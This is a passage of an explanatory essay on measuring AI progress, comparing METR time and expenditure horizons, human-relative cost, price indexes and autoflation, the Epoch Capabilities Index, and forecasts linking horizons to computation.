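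METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. It valued the contributors' time at $150 an hour, which gives the $2,500 per 1% used in the example. After spending more than $10,000, the agents had horizons between zero and about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their final programs. The gains from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were real. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* compares these horizons with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the contest and notes that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.

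Running an agent with a $3,000 horizon twice would give less than twice the gain. METR compares the work to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches soon picks them clean, so a second run adds little. The same agent will therefore have a shorter horizon on a problem where other agents have already taken the easy gains.

METR had little information about the value of the contributors' time, but an error there would affect all the agents. If the agents' curves have similar shapes, the ratios between their horizons would stay roughly the same. The method also needs fairly steady progress, because neither curve is easy to measure in a field where people work for months without result and then make a breakthrough.

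METR also considers an agent that beats people at every budget. Suppose a new agent achieves ten times the engineers' gain whatever the company spends, for example 2% for $500 and 4% for $1,000. The curves never cross, so there is no finite expenditure horizon. The human-relative cost is still meaningful. It is 10 at every score, and it would be 20 for a successor that achieved 20 times the engineers' gain.

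Human-relative cost can't be calculated when an AI produces a result that no person could achieve at any price. Cost-of-pass and the agent's own cost per 1% of improvement still can, because neither needs a human comparison. These two measures can be used to compare AI systems, but only on a task that both systems can do.

### When success lowers the price

All these measures need a price for human work, and AI can change that price. Suppose buyers in one market order logos and contract reviews, both at $200. AI then learns to make good logos for $2 but can't yet review contracts:

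| | Logos | Contract reviews | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 at $200 | 1,000 at $200 | $400,000 |
| After | 20,000 at $2 | 1,000 at $200 | $240,000 |

At current prices, the value of the work has fallen by 40%, although AI has become more capable and the market produces far more. An index based on spending or revenue would show a decline.

Keeping the old prices leads to the opposite error, overstating growth. At $200 each, the 20,000 logos and 1,000 reviews are worth $4.2 million, so output seems to have grown 10.5-fold. But nobody was willing to buy the extra 19,000 logos at $200, and people may now order ten versions of a logo and discard nine.

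Valuing both years' output at the new prices gives a third answer, a rise of only 19%, from $202,000 to $240,000. This treats the original 1,000 logos as worth $2 each, although their buyers willingly paid $200.

Price statisticians have dealt with this problem since the nineteenth century. A Laspeyres index weights by the earlier period's quantities or prices, and a Paasche index by the later period's. A Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two, which here is √(10.5 × 1.19), or about 3.5-fold growth. An average is a reasonable compromise when prices change slowly, because the three indexes are then close together. Here the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes are so far apart that the measured growth depends more on the choice of formula than on what AI did.

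Statistical offices reduce the gap by updating the weights often and linking the short comparisons into a chain. This works well if a price falls over ten years, but it can't help much if the price falls by 99% between one update and the next.

None of these calculations measures the benefit to buyers. The people who would have bought 1,000 logos anyway save $198 on each, or $198,000 in total, which doesn't appear in any company's revenue. The other 19,000 logos are worth between $2 and $200 each to their buyers, so the total benefit could be anything from $198,000 to nearly $4 million. Narrowing that range requires knowing how many logos people would buy at each price in between.

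Mazeika and colleagues include a price index in the Remote Labor Index. Their "autoflation" is the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of completing the whole fixed set of projects:

$$\text{autoflation} = 1 - \frac{\sum \min(\text{human cost},\ \text{cheapest successful AI})}{\sum \text{human cost}}$$

If no AI completes a project, its human cost stays in the sum. In the example, the original 1,000 logos and 1,000 reviews now cost $202,000 instead of $400,000, so autoflation is 49.5%. It would barely change if logos cost 2 cents each, because the contract reviews make up nearly all of the remaining cost. Autoflation therefore rises mainly when AI becomes able to do new kinds of work, while further price cuts on work it can already do soon have little effect. This makes it a better guide to ability than total spending, at least for a fixed set of projects.

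The formula includes the agent's cost but not the time the client spends checking the work. A fixed set of projects also becomes dated. Most of the projects with known dates are from the past five years, and their prices aren't adjusted for inflation, so the prices probably understate what the work would cost now.

What people buy may also change. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets, more hours and new combinations of skills in AI-related projects. The average price of a project can rise because clients are asking for more, even as the price of a single task falls. A higher average price therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI has made freelance work more expensive.

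### The case for money

Lewis, who doubts that any existing scale measures general capability, thinks economic measures are perhaps the least bad summary. They avoid the question of what capability means. The amount customers will pay for an upgrade shows how much the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the new model is. It is also clear why a doubling of unemployment would matter, while the importance of a capability index reaching 300 has to be explained.

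The argument is convincing for economic questions, such as whether to buy a system or how many people to hire. It is weaker as a case for using money as a unit of capability, because a price also depends on things unrelated to the AI.

Wages are the most obvious of these. Dividing average price by average time gives about $22 an hour for the Remote Labor Index and $45 for GDPval, while METR used $150 for NanoGPT. At those rates, replacing 100 hours of work is worth $2,200, $4,500 or $15,000. The jobs differ, but pay for the same job also varies widely between countries. If wages were a sixth of the American level, GPT-5's saving on an average GDPval task would drop from $54 to about $8. The ratio would barely change, from 1.18 to 1.16, because the lower-paid workers would also do the checking. Ratios are less stable where the AI is expensive. In the engineering example, a human-relative cost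 of 4 would fall to 0.67, so hiring people would cost the company less than using the AI.

Economic effects also arrive late. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, since companies had to change their procedures and governments had to change their rules. They built GDPval to measure what models can do before AI spreads in the same way. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) uses GDPval as an example of a fundamentally flawed approach to predicting when AI will be able to do people's jobs. GDPval's own results support part of this criticism. Its tasks come with full instructions, but part of a real job is working out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers left such details out.

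Lewis accepts that economic indicators currently disagree. AI companies' revenue and investment have grown roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment is hard to see. Early gains from AI may make work more pleasant before they raise output, and a model may be good enough for a job long before a convenient product uses it. In either case, monetary measures would not show the change until years after the ability appeared.

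Some of the most important things an AI can do have no useful price. A mathematical proof may bring in nothing for decades, and a free chatbot that persuades someone to see a doctor in time adds nothing to its developer's revenue. Prices also leave out harm, which is a more serious problem. A model that helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers might earn its developer a few dollars, and even the ransom would be a poor measure of the harm to the patients.

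## Do the units agree on how fast AI is improving?

Total spending on AI work can fall while AI gets better. Units based on test results are rarely that misleading, and they mostly rank models in the same order. They agree less on the size of each gain, and least on whether progress is speeding up.

### A straight line in one unit is an exponential in another

Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, and each scores 5 points more than the last on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose also that 5 points always double the time horizon, and that success falls off with task length at METR's usual slope. The same five models then look like this:

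| Release | ECI | Time horizon | Odds of finishing a one-hour task | Chance of finishing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 15 minutes | 0.3 to 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 135 | 30 minutes | 0.55 to 1 | 35% |
| 3 | 140 | 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 145 | 2 hours | 1.8 to 1 | 65% |
| 5 | 150 | 4 hours | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |

The index rises in a straight line, while the horizon, measured in hours, and the odds of success grow exponentially. The chance of success rises fastest in the middle and then slows. The claim that "AI is improving exponentially" is therefore true of these models when progress is measured in hours, but not when it is measured in index points.

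Whether progress is "accelerating" also depends on the unit. In plain hours, each release brings a bigger gain than the one before, even though the doubling time never changes. People who say progress is accelerating usually mean that the doubling time is getting shorter, which would bend the line of index points upward. But stretching the scale in the right places can straighten any rising curve, so this bend depends on the unit too. A bend is more convincing when it appears at the same time in two units built in different ways.

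### How well the index and the horizon match

To convert one unit into the other, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both an index value and a time horizon, and checked it on the rest:

$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

*C* is the paper's capability score before Epoch AI rescaled it for the public index. The horizon doubles each time *C* rises by 0.19. On the public scale that is 4.5 or 5.5 points, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is used to set the 130-point level. Either figure fits Epoch AI's rule of thumb of about 5 points per doubling.

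The formula gives 108 minutes for o3, which METR measured at 110. It gives about three hours for GPT-5, which METR put at 2 hours 17 minutes, and 37 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR put at about an hour. These estimates are useful but can easily be wrong by half. Single benchmarks usually do worse. Among the 18 with enough data, the typical one explained 62% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 85% for the index.

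*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used a similar fit to predict a 16-hour horizon for Claude Mythos before METR had tested it. The fit explained 97.7% of the variation among the 14 models from the reasoning era. But METR's tasks at the time could not measure horizons above 16 hours reliably, so nobody could check the prediction properly.

Converting a forecast into hours also magnifies its uncertainty. The Rosetta Stone paper found that frontier models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. After three years, forecasts based on the two ends of that interval differ by 0.66 units, which converts to an elevenfold difference in the horizon.

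### The same models in several units

The index values come from Epoch AI's August 2026 table, and the horizons come from METR. Lewis cites both for Claude Opus. The last column shows the share of freelance projects that each model completed to a client's standard.

| Model | Released | ECI | 50% time horizon | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | about 1 hour | – |
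| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 1 h 50 min | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2 h 17 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 4 h 53 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.6 | 12 h | – |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.6 | – | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 158.3 | – | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | – | 15.8% |

The order of the models is mostly the same in every column. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are an exception, because they are level on the index but Opus 4.5 has a horizon twice as long. Neither measurement is precise enough to show which model is ahead. For example, the index range for Opus 4.5 is 146.6 to 155.9. Changing the kind of work can reverse the order more clearly. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on GDPval's office tasks when they launched, although GPT-5 is nearly 6 index points ahead of it. Training computation is a worse guide to the order. By Epoch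 AI's rough estimates, training Grok 4 took almost eight times as much computation as training GPT-5, but Grok 4 has an index value of only 147.1.

The sizes of the gains agree less well. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the index rose by 5.9 points and the horizon by 1.3 doublings, or 4.6 points per doubling, which is close to the rule of thumb. The ratio was about 9 points per doubling from o3 to GPT-5, but only 3.8 over the whole period from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6. METR changed its tasks partway through, which may explain some of the variation. The rule is good enough for converting a year or two of progress, but not for judging a single upgrade. For example, Fable 5 is less than 3 points above Opus 4.8, which by the rule means a horizon about one and a half times as long, but it completed nearly twice as many freelance projects.

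### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful comparison of trends. It used four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index of results on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine learning code for unusual problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, another was a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, and a third was a line that could bend once. The other five steepen smoothly, and the most extreme is a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the horizon before fitting the curves, so a straight line for that measure means a constant doubling time.

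A flexible curve can fit old data well and still predict badly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured its errors over the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated. On ECI, the horizon and the mathematics index, progress was clearly faster than a single straight line allows. The pair of lines predicted best overall, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and then improving two to three times as fast as other models had. Several of the smooth curves did nearly as well, so the study is much better evidence that progress sped up than for any particular growth rate.

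WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its data best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained them for these conditions. There was also only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes any acceleration hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning best. Epoch AI warns that other skills may not have sped up in the same way.

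The Rosetta Stone paper had already found an acceleration in its own scores, which rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards. Under the paper's formula, these rates correspond to doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months, close to METR's original estimate of seven months and its latest of 3.6. The paper's finding is weak evidence on its own, because its method wrongly detected acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

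The April 2024 date is also awkward because it is some months before the first reasoning models. The method allows for a change in slope but not a sudden jump, so it may have fitted a later jump by starting the steeper line too early.

### Did the tests bend instead?

Lewis suggests that a change in the tests could have distorted both scales in 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which would have tilted the index toward the strengths of reasoning models. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models more sharply than older ones, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep.

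METR's scale also joins two kinds of task. Roughly the easiest quarter are single steps that take a person a few seconds, and most of the others are much longer. Lewis noticed that the models' raw scores began to rise faster at about the point when the models had mastered the short tasks and started solving the long ones.

A steady improvement could produce that pattern. Suppose a model's chance of getting one step right rises from 90% to 95%. Its score on single-step tasks rises by 5 points, but its chance of completing ten steps in a row rises by 25 points, from 35% to 60%.

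Lewis also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every short task it had failed. Its estimated horizon fell by about a quarter despite the better record, because one curve has to fit two sets of tasks that differ in how sharply they separate models. In its original paper, METR also found a steeper trend when it used only the longer tasks, as one would expect if part of the bend came from the join.

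There are several objections to this explanation, some of which Lewis raises. ECI already allows for differences in slope, so steeper benchmarks bend the index only if their curves also differ in shape or if they test a different mix of skills. Older benchmarks may look less steep because most of the models tested on them are recent and score close to the ceiling. The same pattern in the slopes would also appear if models really had improved faster while benchmarks happened to get steeper.

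Comparisons on a single test avoid the problem of joining different tests. OpenAI ran GPT-4o and o1-preview through the same simulated programming contests, and o1-preview was rated 450 Elo points higher. That supports a real jump when reasoning models arrived, but it doesn't show whether progress was faster afterward, which is the part of Epoch AI's result that Lewis's explanation calls most into question. The lack of a bend in the WeirdML trend doesn't settle the disagreement, because Lewis would expect none in a single benchmark and Epoch AI has its own reasons for not finding one.

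A better test would be to run models from 2023 to 2026 on one fixed set of long tasks. If their horizons on those tasks grew at the recent pace throughout, the bend would be a product of the scale. Until someone does this, the jump seems well supported. The faster growth since then seems likely for mathematics and programming, but it is less certain than the jump.

### Release dates and spending

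Even with a single unit, the measured rate depends on which dates are used for the models. Epoch AI lists two dates for o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 and released in April 2025. GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and scored 2.9 index points higher. The index rose at 4.6 points a year if measured from o3's announcement, and at 9.4 if measured from its release. A four-month error matters much less when the rate is measured over several years.

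The number of releases can also mislead. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and no model since has led for much more than three months. Progress could be faster, but it could also be that more companies are competing or that each releases smaller upgrades more often. To guard against this, Epoch AI repeated its tests with the best score available on each day, and again with only the main numbered models from three companies, and its broad conclusions didn't change.

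A model's effort setting affects its score and the apparent size of a gain. On Artificial Analysis's intelligence index, GPT-6 Astra scores 46 at its lowest effort setting and 53 at its highest, while Claude Fable 5.1 scores 47 and 53. Comparing one model's highest setting with the other's lowest could therefore create or hide a gap of 6 or 7 points. Although the models tie at 53 overall, they differ in medicine, where Fable 5.1 scores 58 and GPT-6 Astra scores 52.

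METR distinguishes comparing models' scores at a fixed budget from comparing the budgets they need to reach a fixed score. Suppose a model's score rises by 10 points whenever its budget grows tenfold. A new model that is ten times cheaper at every score is then 10 points better at every budget. If the new model can score 70% and the old one can't exceed 60% at any budget, the new one is infinitely cheaper at 70%. METR cites a 2026 study in which newer models improved mainly in this last way, by succeeding at more tasks and more reliably rather than by using less computation.

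### Accuracy or orders of magnitude of error

Whether a gap between two developers closes or grows can depend on whether we count right answers or errors. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) consider a task made of many steps, each with the same chance of failure, *ε*, as in Ord's half-life model. The number of steps that a model can complete half the time is then about 0.69/*ε*. Cutting the error per step from 1% to 0.5% raises that number from 69 to 138, but it raises the model's chance of completing a ten-step task only from 90% to 95%. The same improvement can therefore be reported as twice the task length, half the errors or a gain of 5 percentage points.

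They then compare two developers. One spends more on training each year, while the other keeps its budget fixed and benefits only from better chips and methods that everyone shares. By their estimate, the second developer moves along the same path at 55% of the speed. The table uses their assumptions, including METR's original doubling time of seven months, and starts both developers at GPT-4:

| Years after GPT-4 | Horizon, growing budget | Horizon, fixed budget | Success on a one-hour task, growing budget | Success on a one-hour task, fixed budget |
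|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 30% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 8 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |

The lead in hours keeps growing. The lead in success rates widens from 21 percentage points to 33 and then shrinks to about 7.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap between the two developers eventually closes if the measure has an upper limit, as a success rate does. If the measure has no upper limit and grows smoothly enough, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of training computation. Almost no measure in use grows that slowly. The count of nines and the horizon therefore both show a lasting lead, even where accuracy shows the two developers converging.

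Chess shows that both descriptions can be right. The best engines keep getting stronger against one another, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so anyone who only wants to beat people gains nothing from a stronger engine. Which measure to use depends on what the extra ability is for. The argument also depends on new methods eventually reaching everyone, and a company that keeps its methods secret could hold its lead for longer.

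### Tying horizons to computation

If horizons depend mainly on computation, a forecast of one can be converted into a forecast of the other. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that the pace of algorithmic progress depends on how much computation researchers have for experiments. Once growth has settled down, these assumptions give

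$$\text{growth rate of horizon} = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) \times \text{growth rate of computation}$$

Here *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon grows when training computation grows by 1% and methods stay the same. The fraction *λ*/*β* accounts for the better methods that come from more experiments. The paper uses about 0.45 for *γ* and 0.95 for *λ*/*β*, so the horizon should grow about 0.9 times as fast as computation. If computation doubles every six months, the horizon doubles every seven months or slightly less.

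To check the assumption that *γ* is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families. However, the Qwen horizons were inferred from benchmark scores, and the curve flattened somewhat among the largest models.

Their slope also shows a weakness in converting through error rates. It implies that doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much training computation. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error takes about 90 times as much, although in their simple model, halving the error per step doubles the horizon. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that Fogelson and colleagues estimate errors from the prediction of single tokens, which is a poor guide to how often an agent fails at a step of real work.

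The forecast is sensitive to spending plans. OpenAI projected that its computation would grow more slowly from about 2028. In the model, that slowdown delays a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033 at 50% success, and by seven years at 80% success. The model treats computation as the only limit on research, so it rules out a runaway loop in which AI systems doing research speed up progress without more computation.

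The model fits growth since 2024 badly. Under it, a tenfold yearly rise in the horizon would require computation to grow more than thirteenfold a year, but computation has historically grown three- to fourfold. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the extra growth to reinforcement learning, which improved AI models without a matching rise in total computation, and expects the effect to fade once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of that computation. If so, the model may describe long-run growth better than growth over the past two years.

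### Checking a claimed rate

Take the claim in *METR Time Horizons* that AI models are improving about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

The claim sounds less dramatic in index points. A tenfold rise is 3.3 doublings, or about 17 points by the rule of thumb, and a threefold rise is about 8 points, so "ten times instead of three" becomes "twice as fast". The index actually gained 13.7 points in the little over 11 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, which is somewhat less than the claim implies but much closer to the new pace than to the old one.

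The next step is to vary the reference. Timing faster or slower engineers would change every horizon but hardly affect the growth rate. Changing the success level matters more. According to Lewis, the horizon grew by 145% from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 at 50% success, but only by about 40% at 80% success. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that at 80% the newer model was roughly on the existing trend. Other useful checks are moving the start and end dates by a few months and looking for a test that developers haven't trained for, such as WeirdML, where the speed-up disappears.

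After these checks, "tenfold" still describes the growth in the length of software tasks that models complete half the time. Progress in mathematics and programming roughly doubled in speed in both units, provided that new tests didn't distort the scales. The claim that AI as a whole is improving tenfold a year is supported only when progress is measured in hours.
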